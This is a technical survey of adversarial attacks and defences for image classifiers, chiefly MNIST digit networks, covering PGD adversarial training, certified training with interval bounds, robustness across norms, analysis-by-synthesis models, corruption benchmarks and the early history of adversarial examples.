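The failure of defensive distillation left the question of what a defence should aim for, if stopping the known attacks isn't enough. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

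The average runs over images x with labels y. The attack, in brackets, is now part of training the weights θ. If the maximum for an image is small enough, no attack within the budget, known or unknown, can succeed on that image.

Earlier adversarial training roughly approximates the formula by estimating the maximum from a single gradient. This works fairly well when ε is small, because the loss is then close to linear, but it fails at ε = 0.3. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step examples learned to handle the narrow set of images that the fast gradient sign method produces. These networks classified ordinary digits poorly and had no resistance to an attack with many steps.

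Testing with a one-step attack is just as unreliable. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method when each pixel could change by up to 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be 70% accurate against every attack within that limit.

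Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, as Biggio and colleagues had done in 2013, with two main changes. The search starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the digit rather than from the digit itself, and each step moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01.

An ordinary training step then updates the network on the altered digits. Danskin's theorem justifies this because it implies that the gradient at the worst image can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds for a network with rectified units, but in practice the loss on attacked digits fell steadily during training.

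PGD can also miss the worst change, as the flat regions found in 2013 had shown. To see how serious this was, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images. The runs ended at many altered images that were far apart, but their losses were all similar, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. The experiment is good evidence about gradient searches, but it provides little evidence about isolated weak points that such searches can't reach.

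The size of the network also mattered. A small convolutional network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, could learn to classify ordinary digits, but with PGD training it gave the same answer for every image. The main MNIST network had 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it correctly classified 99.2% of test digits, but only 6.4% when they were altered by the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. The table shows the results of PGD training at the same ε.

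| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| PGD against a separately trained copy, 100 steps, 20 starts | 95.7% |

For the same network and budget, robust accuracy ranges from 95.6% to 89.3%, depending on the strength of the attack. Robust accuracy must therefore be reported with the attack used, as well as the norm and ε. The last row is reassuring because changes made for another network reduced accuracy less than changes made for this one, whereas in 2014 they had reduced it more.

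### A proof in place of an attack

Robust accuracy measured with any attack is an upper bound on the share of digits that are safe, since a better search might fool the network on more of them. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because it counts a digit only if the network reads it correctly and a program can prove that no change within the budget alters the answer.

One way to get a proof is interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) illustrates it with a tiny network that computes 2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the rectified unit's value lies between 0 and 2, and so does the final output. This proves that no inputs in that range can make the output negative, without testing any of them individually.

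For a digit, each pixel starts with an interval that reaches 0.3 above and below its value, cut off at 0 and 1. If the intervals entering a unit have midpoints cᵢ and half-widths rᵢ, its weighted sum has

- a midpoint of w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b;
- a half-width of |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + …

When every half-width is ε, the second line equals ε‖w‖₁, the largest change an attacker can make to a linear score. A rectified unit then replaces any negative end of the interval with zero. The program continues layer by layer until it has an interval for the correct digit's lead over each of the other nine. If all nine intervals lie above zero, the program certifies the image.

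The bounds are safe but can be very loose, because they ignore that units share inputs. If two units both output x, which lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0. The method uses only each unit's range, so it bounds the difference between −2 and 2. This looseness grows over the layers, like the product of Lipschitz constants that made the 2013 guarantee useless.

Certified training deals with this by fitting the network to the method. It computes the loss from the worst values that the final intervals allow, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss, whereas the loss used in PGD training can be. After training, a slower program called a verifier checks the images that plain intervals can't settle. It uses tighter bounds and splits hard cases in two, for example by whether a unit is on or off. The number of cases can grow exponentially,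 so researchers set a time limit for each image.

Mao and colleagues measured accuracy under attack and certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Their PGD-trained network kept 93.83% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network's true figure could be much lower, although there is no known evidence that it is. A network trained with interval bounds kept 94.30% accuracy under attack and had a certified accuracy of 93.80%, so its true figure is known to within half a percentage point.

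The best certified accuracy on MNIST at this budget is now 94.00%, with 98.52% accuracy on unaltered digits. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, obtained it with plain interval bound propagation, using an optimiser to search for the best training settings. More elaborate methods tuned in the same way reached almost the same accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues concluded that this approach has probably reached its limit on MNIST. They chose the settings using the test set, as others in the field do. On a dataset of colour photographs, choosing the settings with separate images gave worse results, so the 94.00% figure is probably slightly too high.

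Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, came within two images in 10,000 of that figure, with 93.98% of digits certified and 98.85% accuracy on unaltered digits. They also used distillation. Training with interval bounds keeps the network's robustness provable, and the network also learns to give attacked digits the probabilities that a PGD-trained network gives the originals. A hidden gradient could not inflate this result, because the verifier checks the whole range of permitted changes and doesn't rely on an attack failing.

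### Robust accuracy in 2026

Adversarial training with PGD is still the standard way to make a digit network resist attack. In October 2026, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues used the 2017 network design to test whether training could attack fewer images (*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*). Their method distorts each digit slightly and measures how much the network's scores change relative to the pixels. It then runs PGD only on the digits with the largest relative change. The results are averages over three runs.

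| Training | Share of digits attacked | Unaltered digits | Under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 99.36% | 0.29% |
| Adversarial | all | 98.71% | 93.86% |
| Adversarial, most sensitive digits | 20% | 98.77% | 93.52% |
| Adversarial, random digits | 20% | 97.29% | 91.82% |

The budget was 0.3, with steps of 0.01. Asante and colleagues write the norm only as a general Lp, but it was probably L-infinity. Mądry and colleagues used the same values for L-infinity, and an L2 budget of 0.3 would be far too small to bring an ordinary network's accuracy down to 0.29%. All these figures are for that one kind of change, and the same networks can do much worse on others.

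An ordinary digit network is as easy to fool as ever. It misreads 0.64% of unaltered digits and nearly all attacked ones. With adversarial training, it reads most attacked digits correctly, but its error on unaltered ones doubles to 1.29%. In 2014, adversarial training had lowered the error on unaltered digits, though with a different network, a weaker attack and a slightly smaller limit on the size of the changes.

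Attacking a fifth of the training digits, chosen for their sensitivity, gave almost the same protection as attacking all of them, and even a random fifth gave 91.82%. Oddly, although four-fifths of the random version's training images were unaltered, it read unaltered digits less accurately than the network trained only on attacked ones. The random version may have been poorly tuned, which could explain some of the advantage of choosing sensitive digits.

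The closest match to the 93.86% in the 2017 results is 93.2%, for an attack with 40 steps and a single start. The 89.3% reported that year came from an attack with 100 steps and 20 starts. On this evidence, the accuracy that PGD training achieves with this network has risen by less than one percentage point in nine years. Certified training has gained more. Mao and colleagues report that the best certified accuracy at this budget was 89% in a benchmark published in 2023. The proofs of 2026 cover slightly more digits than the adversarially trained network of Asante and colleagues classified correctly under attack.

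## Failures that remain in robust digit models

The adversarially trained network of 2017 correctly classifies about nine in ten test digits when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3. This figure covers only one norm and one perturbation limit. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used the network's published weights to attack it under three norms.

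### The same network under other norms

For each norm, the team ran several attacks and kept the smallest successful change for each digit. The table gives the median size of these changes, then the accuracy when changes are limited to 1.5 for L2, 0.3 for L-infinity and 12 pixels for L0.

| Model | L2 | L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 1.1; 8% | 0.08; 0% | 9 pixels; 19% |
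| Adversarially trained network | 1.4; 35% | 0.34; 88% | 4 pixels; 0% |
| Convolutional network with binarised input | 0.9; 3% | 0.34; 64% | 11 pixels; 38% |

Adversarial training made the network four times harder to fool under L-infinity, the norm used in training. The gain was small under L2, and under L0 the network became easier to fool than an ordinary one. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half of the digits.

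The weakness in L2 is easy to miss. The 2017 paper had reported a median L2 change above 5, and the gradient attacks that Schott and colleagues tried left the network's accuracy at 88% or higher. The Boundary Attack cut it to 37%. This attack doesn't compute gradients, so flat regions of the loss can't stop it. It uses only the network's predicted labels, starting from an image that the network misclassifies and moving it towards the original digit while the label stays wrong.

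For L0, the team wrote a new attack that also needs only the network's answers. It adds black and white specks to the image until the network misclassifies it, then goes through the changed pixels one at a time, resetting each one if the answer stays wrong without that change.

### What a threshold does to one pixel

Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 undoes most changes of 0.3, and would also have undone the 0.25 changes used in 2014. If an attacker raises a blank pixel to 0.3, rounding returns it to 0. A change of 0.3 can move a pixel across the threshold only if the pixel starts between 0.2 and 0.8, and few MNIST pixels do.

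The third row of the table shows the effect of binarisation alone. The median L-infinity change is 0.34, the same as for the adversarially trained network, without any training on attacked digits. Schott and colleagues concluded that the adversarially trained network does not do much better than binarisation. That is fair for the median, but at a budget of exactly 0.3 the adversarially trained network was 24 percentage points more accurate, so it had learned something more, perhaps how to handle the grey edges of strokes.

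A threshold gives no such protection in the other norms. An attacker limited to an L2 change of 1.5 can raise nine blank pixels to 0.5, since 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. Rounding turns all nine into full ink, so the network receives a change with an L2 length of 3, twice the attacker's limit. This fits the binarised network's L2 results, which were slightly worse than the ordinary network's. In L0, the attacker can change each chosen pixel completely, so rounding removes nothing.

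The adversarially trained network has no built-in threshold, but its first layer could learn something similar, because a rectified unit with a negative bias outputs zero when the ink is faint.

Schott and colleagues also repeated the inversion experiments. Starting from noise, they searched for images that a network would classify as a chosen digit with a probability of at least 0.9. The adversarially trained network, like the ordinary one, reached this confidence on images that nobody could read. They published examples but no success rate.

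### Classifying by the best reconstruction

Their own model, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), learns what each digit looks like. It uses variational autoencoders, networks that learn to generate images from a short list of numbers, and has a separate one for each digit:

1. Train the autoencoder for "3" only on 3s, the one for "4" only on 4s, and so on. Each learns to draw its digit from eight numbers, z.
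2. For a new image x, search each autoencoder for the z that reproduces x best. The program tries 8,000 random settings and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps.
3. Score each digit c by its best reconstruction.
4. Answer with the digit that has the highest score.

Apart from a constant, the score is

ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ],

where G_c(z) is the image drawn from z, σ sets how heavily the score counts differences between the two images, and the penalty discourages unusual settings of z. An attacker who changes x by an L2 distance of ε can change its distance to any given drawing by at most ε. The scores therefore can't jump after a small change, as they can in an ordinary network.

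From this the team calculated a radius around each test digit, averaging 0.69 in L2 distance, within which the answer should not change. The calculation assumes that step 2 finds the best possible drawing, so the radius is a careful estimate and not a proof.

ABS also adds a small constant to each digit's evidence before turning it into probabilities. If no autoencoder can reproduce the image, the constants dominate and all ten digits get about the same probability. The search that started from noise found no image that ABS classified confidently.

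A variant, Binary ABS, rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 before classifying. The figures below use the same budgets as before and include, for comparison, a classifier that looks up the nearest training image.

| Model | L2 | L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 2.3; 80% | 0.23; 8% | 22 pixels; 78% |
| Binary ABS | 1.3; 39% | 0.44; 77% | 36 pixels; 82% |
| Nearest training image | 1.5; 53% | 0.19; 22% | 10 pixels; 34% |

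Both versions of ABS classify 99% of unaltered digits correctly, but neither is robust in every norm. Plain ABS loses almost all of its accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The threshold in Binary ABS fixes this but removes much of the model's resistance to L2 perturbations. The adversarially trained network outperforms Binary ABS at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, for which it was trained, but Binary ABS would be clearly ahead at 0.35.

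Many of the altered digits that fool ABS resemble a mixture of two digits, so a person might also hesitate over them, whereas the changes that fool the adversarially trained network are visible but make little sense to a person.

Schott and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in the evaluation. ABS runs a search for every image and gives an attacker no direct gradient, so many standard attacks had to estimate one. To compensate, they designed an attack for ABS that pulls the image towards the best drawing of a wrong digit, and published the weights for others to attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares ABS with networks trained on several norms at once, but copies the ABS figures from 2018 and treats them as upper bounds. ABS is also hard to scale. A first attempt on small colour photographs was only 54% accurate, and *Adversarial Examples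 in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that Binary ABS works only on greyscale images.

An independent experiment supports the claim that ABS classifies images more like people do. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) started from noise and searched for images that two models classified with high confidence as different digits, such as a 7 and a 3, so that at least one model had to be wrong. They did this for all 36 pairs of nine MNIST models, then showed 720 of the images and 100 ordinary test digits to 30 people, who rated how likely each digit was to be present in each image.

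The images usually meant nothing to people when both models in a pair had been trained only to tell digits apart. If one of the models was ABS, the image was almost always a recognisable digit that ABS had classified correctly. ABS predicted the human ratings best of the nine models, though it did not fully match them. Ten ordinary networks, one per digit, predicted them less well, so ABS's advantage doesn't come merely from having a separate network for each class.

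### A certified answer that is wrong

All these attacks change the model's answer without changing which digit people see. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the opposite attack, which stays within the allowed amount of change but makes people see a different digit while the model's answer stays the same. In one example, altering 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

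Their program alters test digits without using any model. It slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training images of other digits, then finds the one closest to the test digit. For the L-infinity version, it moves the test digit towards that match as far as the limit on changes allows. For L0, it copies only the patches of pixels that change which digit a person would read. The team made 100 altered digits for each limit, and one member also edited 50 test digits by hand.

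Forty readers each classified 100 images, half of them unmodified. All the readers agreed on 98 out of 100 unmodified digits. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of readers agreed on a new digit.

| Alteration | Share that became another digit |
|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average when successful | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by program | 37% |
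| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The jump between the two hand-edited rows comes from how much the strokes can change. With a limit of 0.3, an old stroke can fade only to 0.7 and a new one can reach only 0.3, so the old digit still stands out. With a limit of 0.4, the old stroke can fade to 0.6 and the new one can reach 0.4, so the two are almost equally dark.

The team then tested a network that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019 with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 program-made images for that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof. It agreed with the human readers on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%), almost exactly the share of images that the program had failed to turn into another digit. On the hand-edited images, agreement was 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer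 stays the same, and the answer should change when an edit turns the image into a different digit.

Other robust models had the same fault. The next table shows how often each model agreed with people, counting only images that had become a different digit.

| Model | L0 | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD-trained at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
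| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The middle column is based on about 21 images, so a single image shifts a result by nearly five percentage points. Still, every defended model did worse than the undefended one. The PGD-trained network was never meant to handle L0 changes or a budget of 0.4, so only its 0% counts as a failure of the robustness claimed for it. In a separate series of networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, and networks trained with budgets below 0.1 already did worse than an undefended one.

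These results also matter at the standard budget of 0.3, where the best certified accuracy is now 94%. If the 100 test digits are typical, a program can turn about 21% of digits into a different digit within that budget. At least 15% of digits would then be both certified and changeable in this way, and the network would be guaranteed to give their altered versions the original label, even though people would read them as a different digit. Nobody has run that test on the 94% network, and a sample of 100 leaves a wide margin of error.

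### Too sensitive or not sensitive enough

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no limit on perturbation size avoids both faults. A small shift leaves the digit as it was, yet it can change the image more than the smallest edit that makes people read a different digit.

- If the training budget is below ε*(x), the model may still misread some of those larger, harmless changes. It is too sensitive.
- If the budget is above ε*(x), a model that meets it must keep its old answer on an image that people read as another digit. It is not sensitive enough.

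A better measure of distance would remove the dilemma, but finding a perfect one is provably as hard as reading the digits. If a measure always placed two 3s closer together than a 3 and an 8, a program could read a digit by comparing it with one stored example of each and choosing the nearest.

The second half of this argument follows logically, but the first describes only what may happen, since a model trained with a small budget could also learn to handle larger harmless changes in some other way. People avoid both failures. The argument therefore limits what training on a norm alone can guarantee, but leaves open how good a classifier could be.

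Oddly, a network can ignore such meaningful changes and still read ordinary test digits well. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to MNIST's digits being centred and similar in size, which makes crude clues work better than they would on handwriting in general. For example, the number of pixels darker than 0.5 is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, and it survives changes of 0.4. When the team also rotated and shifted the training digits, it was harder to make networks robust at large budgets, and the labels from those that became robust matched people's more often. At large budgets, these networks still did worse than an undefended network.

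### Fog, stripes and brightness

Ordinary image corruptions can make a digit hard for a classifier to read, even without an attack. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 corruptions, chosen from 31 candidates, to the MNIST test set. The 15 include noise, blur, shifts, rotations, fog, splashes, a zigzag line drawn across the digit, and an inverted stripe down the middle. Mu and Gilmer set the strength of each to expose weaknesses in convolutional networks while keeping the digit readable, and they checked readability by looking at the images themselves.

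Averaged over sixteen conditions, including the unaltered digits, an ordinary convolutional network had an accuracy of 91.2%. All the published defences did worse. Three adversarially trained networks scored between 78.9% and 81.1%, ABS scored 82.5%, and a capsule network, which groups its units to represent parts of an object, scored 77.6%. The table shows where the differences arose.

| Test images | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network | ABS |
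|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 44.6% | 98.1% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 57.5% | 97.1% |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5% | 62.5% | 24.4% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 52.1% |
| Shear | 97.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Edges only | 67.2% | 79.8% | 62.8% |

The first four corruptions in the table account for about four-fifths of the gap between the ordinary network and the PGD-trained one. The two networks were nearly equal on most kinds of blur and distortion, and the PGD-trained network was better on images reduced to outlines.

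Mu and Gilmer blame the learned threshold, which fits the pattern of failures. Brightening raises the value of the blank background, and once it passes 0.5, a threshold turns the entire image into ink. Fog does the same in patches. Impulse noise flips single pixels completely, like an L0 attack. Earlier work had found that adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images from a set of colour photographs, where pixels take all values, so the drop in accuracy may be specific to MNIST. The defended networks also had different architectures from the ordinary one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of architecture.

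Adding the corruptions to the training set helps mainly with the corruptions that were added. A network trained on one corruption correctly classified about 99% of digits with that corruption. When Mu and Gilmer trained on 30 of the 31 corruptions and tested on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. When the stripe was left out, accuracy on it fell from 91.5% to 75.4%.

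*RECAP* (2026) uses the name MNIST-C for a different dataset, which applies 15 corruptions from a benchmark for photographs, including snow and frost, at five strengths each. Scores on the two datasets aren't comparable.

### Certifying several norms together

Newer work tries to fix the narrow robustness that Schott and colleagues found. Jiang, Cheung and Singh trained digit networks with certified methods for one or two norms, then measured certified accuracy in three (*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, 2024, revised 2026). The last column counts only digits with a robustness proof for all three norms.

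| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity 0.3 | L2 1.0 | L1 2.0 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 98.7% | 92.1% | 69.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| L2 only | 99.4% | 0% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 0% |
| Both, with their full method | 98.0% | 89.4% | 85.9% | 71.5% | 70.5% |

An L1 budget of 2 lets an attacker turn two blank pixels fully black. One network is provably robust on 92% of digits under L-infinity changes, but on only 39% under this L1 budget. Another training method uses whichever of two norms is worse for each image and pushes the network to have similar safety margins in both. It nearly doubled the share of digits with proven robustness in all three norms (L1, L2 and L-infinity) and lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by 0.7 percentage points. The proven shares are lower bounds on actual robustness, and they are probably looser for L2 because the training method encloses the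 round L2 region in a box.

Some of the protection carried over to changes that were not part of the training. The figure rose from 68.9% to 77.4% against an attacker who can rewrite any two-by-two patch of pixels, but the improvement was at most 0.6 percentage points against rotation, scaling and similar distortions.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives another reason to prove robustness separately for each kind of change. It compares classifiers on digits that have been sheared, or slanted sideways. Two of them had similar accuracy on these digits, but at the larger of two permitted amounts of change, a verifier could guarantee the answer for 73.8% of the tested digits with one classifier and only 37.0% with the other.

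### A budget as a minimum requirement

Defenders of norm budgets reply that researchers never meant them to define robustness. In the broad sense, an adversarial example is any input designed to make a model answer wrongly, and a person has to decide what counts as wrong. Tramèr and colleagues describe the budget as a customary simplification of that definition, adopted because the full version is hard to work with. On this view, withstanding faint changes to each pixel is a first requirement for robustness. Jiang and colleagues go further and call robustness in the norms the "bedrock" for resisting other changes.

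The reply works well for the first of Schott and colleagues' findings, because if a network resists L-infinity changes but fails against L0 changes, the remedy is to add tests. The MNIST-C results are harder to answer this way, because the networks that met the requirement had become worse at reading brightened and foggy digits. Jiang and colleagues' own results offer some support for the word "bedrock" for patches, but very little for distortions of digits.

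The reply holds for the altered digits of 2020 only if the budget is small enough. A perfect reader should be able to meet a minimum requirement, but it would change its answer when an edit turns a 3 into a 5. Human readers failed the requirement by changing their answers on 88% of the hand-edited digits at a budget of 0.4, and on 26% at 0.3.

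## How the digit experiments compare and what later research confirmed

Each group behind the early digit experiments chose its own measure of change, so the published sizes are not directly comparable. For example, a budget of 0.3 in L-infinity allows different changes from a budget of 0.3 in L2. The table lists the main experiments by date.

| Year | Source | Model | Permitted change | Images altered | Measurement |
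|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | Linden and Kindermann | Multilayer network | Any change to a random pattern | No real digits | Whether the result gets a confident answer |
| 2006 | Globerson and Roweis | Linear SVM, two digits | Erasing 50 pixels | Three printed examples | Which pixels matter most |
| 2013 | Biggio and colleagues | SVM, two digits | L1 of at most 19.6 | One 3 | Fall in the score for "3" |
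| 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues | Softmax regressions and small networks | Any, as small as possible | Whole training set | Average smallest change that causes an error |
| 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues | Softmax regression, maxout and RBF networks | Every pixel by 0.25 | Whole test set | Error rate and confidence |

### The changes on a common scale

Converting one norm into another usually gives a range, because an attacker can spread the same total change over many pixels or concentrate it in a few. For example, an L1 limit of 19.6 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each by 0.025, which gives an L2 distance of 0.7. The same total concentrated in 19 fully changed pixels and part of a twentieth gives an L2 distance of 4.4. The next table applies this reasoning to all four attacks on real digits, assuming that each attacker uses the full change allowed. For Szegedy and colleagues, it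 uses the average for their smaller sigmoid network.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 erased pixels (2006) | 50 | up to 50 | up to 7.1 | up to 1 |
| The 3 pushed towards a 7 (2013) | 20 to 784 | 19.6 | 0.7 to 4.4 | 0.025 to 1 |
| Smallest change (2013) | 3 to 784 | 2.8 to 45 | 1.6 | 0.058 to 1 |
| Fast gradient sign method (2014) | up to 784 | up to 196 | up to 7 | 0.25 |

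The 2006 and 2014 changes are almost the same size in L2. In L1, the 2014 change can be four times as large as the 2006 change, but in L-infinity it is only a quarter as large. We can't tell from the limit Biggio and colleagues published whether their altered 3 changed more in L2 than a typical digit in the other 2013 experiment.

A person would easily notice the erased strokes of 2006, the altered 3 of 2013 and the loss of contrast in 2014. The smallest changes of 2013 are the hardest to spot, but even those can be visible as faint smudges. None of the four groups reported a test with human viewers.

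The numbers also differ in kind, because three of the groups fixed a limit in advance, whereas the 1.6 is an average of the changes found by a search. Some digits needed more change than others, so the average doesn't show how many would still be classified correctly under an attack limited to 1.6. Biggio and Roli make this objection to minimal changes in general. They consider it a misconception that an adversarial example should be as close as possible to the original, and recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the permitted change. Biggio and colleagues drew such curves for PDF files in 2013, but none of the early reports of attacks on digits included one.

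### What the experiments share and where they part

Every experiment used the model itself to search for changes that would fool it. Even the 2006 method, which only sorts pixels, did this, because the gradient of a linear score is its list of weights. Random changes of similar size did far less damage whenever they were tested.

The classifiers did well on ordinary digits before the attack, but their accuracy varied widely. The maxout network of 2014 misread fewer than one test digit in a hundred, while the most heavily regularised softmax regression of 2013 misread one in five. Globerson and Roweis picked pairs of digits on which an ordinary SVM had an error above 5%. A failure is much more surprising in the maxout network than in the other models, so the evidence that a classifier can test well and still have a weakness comes mainly from the networks of 2013 and 2014.

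The two groups chose different measures because they had different motives. Biggio and colleagues came from computer security, so they fixed the attacker's effort and looked for the most confident mistake. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know what a network learns. In the first part of their paper, they examined whether a single hidden unit stands for a recognisable feature. For a convolutional MNIST network, they collected the test images that activated one unit most strongly and found that these shared a feature, such as a rounded stroke at the bottom. Random combinations of units picked out equally coherent groups. According to Biggio and Roli, the team also began looking for small changes in order to understand what networks learn. The team expected that an image's background or the shape of its object would have to change visibly before the network changed its answer.

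### Who discovered adversarial examples

The usual account starts with Szegedy and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues credited them with the discovery in the first sentence of their paper, and many later papers on deep networks do the same. Biggio and Roli object that this puts the start of the field ten years too late.

Biggio and Roli begin their case with the attacks on spam filters of 2004 and 2005. Researchers were also working on defences. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues retrained their filter on simulated attacks, which Biggio and Roli compare to adversarial training. Before 2010, others had proposed spreading a filter's weights more evenly so that a spammer would have to change more words. The NIPS conference held a workshop on learning in adversarial settings in 2007, and a separate workshop series on AI and security reached its tenth edition in 2017.

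In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own PDF detector, an SVM with an RBF kernel, and succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the model was robust because its nonlinear transformation was so hard to invert. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, and that its failure did not show that a better attack would fail. They had asked how to find the features that mattered to a nonlinear model, and realized they could use the gradient. Šrndić and Laskov co-authored the paper that followed, in which gradient attacks evaded detectors of the same general type.

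Biggio and Roli are partly arguing that their own work came first. Their claim that the altered 3 was the first adversarial example on MNIST against a nonlinear algorithm is doubtful, because it is uncertain whether that SVM was nonlinear. Their claim that they were the first to demonstrate transfer is stronger, but it concerns PDF detectors, not digits.

The best argument for Szegedy and colleagues is that the earlier security work had not led anyone to expect their result. Everyone knew that spammers rewrite their messages, but adding twenty words visibly changes a message. Nobody had shown that an accurate network for photographs would call a picture an ostrich after a change that a viewer could hardly see. They also went beyond single examples by altering a whole training set and testing whether the changes transferred. Biggio and Roli accept that the result was surprising and drew far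 more attention to the subject than the earlier work had.

Network inversion is older than either starting point. Linden and Kindermann were already using the gradient to find new inputs by 1989, 24 years before the attacks of 2013. They were not trying to stay close to an original image, so their random patterns are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The patterns fall in what Biggio and Roli call blind spots, regions that contain little training data.

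Who gets credit therefore depends on which claim is meant. The spam researchers of 2004 showed that a few chosen changes can defeat a learned classifier. Biggio and colleagues used gradients to defeat nonlinear classifiers, and Szegedy and colleagues showed that accurate image networks fail on changes people barely see. Biggio and Roli call the two gradient attacks of 2013 a "parallel discovery" from different premises. Recent papers still differ in which work they cite. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), which has Biggio and Roli among its co-authors, cites both 2013 papers for the existence of adversarial examples. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites Szegedy and colleagues and two later papers when introducing the idea.

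### Chosen and random changes to photographs

The same 2014 paper included the first check on photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ε of 0.1 after rescaling the pixels to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered photographs and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. Both figures are close to those for the maxout network on MNIST.

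The gap between chosen and random changes should be wider on photographs than on digits, according to the arithmetic of weighted sums. The factor is the square root of the number of input values, which is 28 for an MNIST digit, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 values, and about 390 for a typical image with 150,000 values from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

Zhang and colleagues compared random changes with changes found by an attacker across 229 trained models and seven datasets, one of them MNIST and most of the others photographs. They measured resistance to random changes by probabilistic robustness, the probability that the answer stays correct when a perturbation is drawn at random from within the allowed limit. If 999 out of 1,000 random changes leave a photograph correctly classified, its probabilistic robustness is 0.999, but an attacker who finds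 the remaining change still succeeds.

Later research found that training on random changes kept accuracy on ordinary images high and made models resist random changes, but protected them much less against changes chosen to fool them. This agrees with the 2014 tests of training on noisy digits. Adversarial training improved resistance to both kinds of change.

### Transfer and a robot's camera

Adversarial examples also transfer between photograph classifiers, but less predictably than the first digit results suggested. Gupta and colleagues found in 2025 that raising an already large budget did not help, and in 2026 work on deepfake detectors, success depended heavily on what the two models had in common.

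The evidence here for physical objects is older and less direct. Biggio and Roli report an attack on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot trained to recognise 28 objects such as cups and bottles of detergent. A deep network extracted features from each camera image, and an SVM classified them. Small changes to the image made the system misclassify a laundry detergent as a cup.

The researchers then added a rule that rejected any image whose features lay far from those of the training images. The rule helped only against small changes, because larger ones made the image's features indistinguishable from those of another object, even though the picture still looked nothing like that object. The attack on iCub changed the image rather than the object itself, so it doesn't show whether paint or a sticker would have the same effect.

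### Adversarial training on harder images

Adversarial training works on photographs, but much less well than on MNIST. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images per network and norm. They combined several attacks and kept the smallest successful change to each image. The table compares their best L-infinity results with the MNIST figure for a network trained with interval bounds and tested with AutoAttack.

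| Images | Values per image | Budget, in steps of 1/255 | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 76.5 | about 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8 | about 68% |
| ImageNet | about 150,000 | 4 | about 54% |

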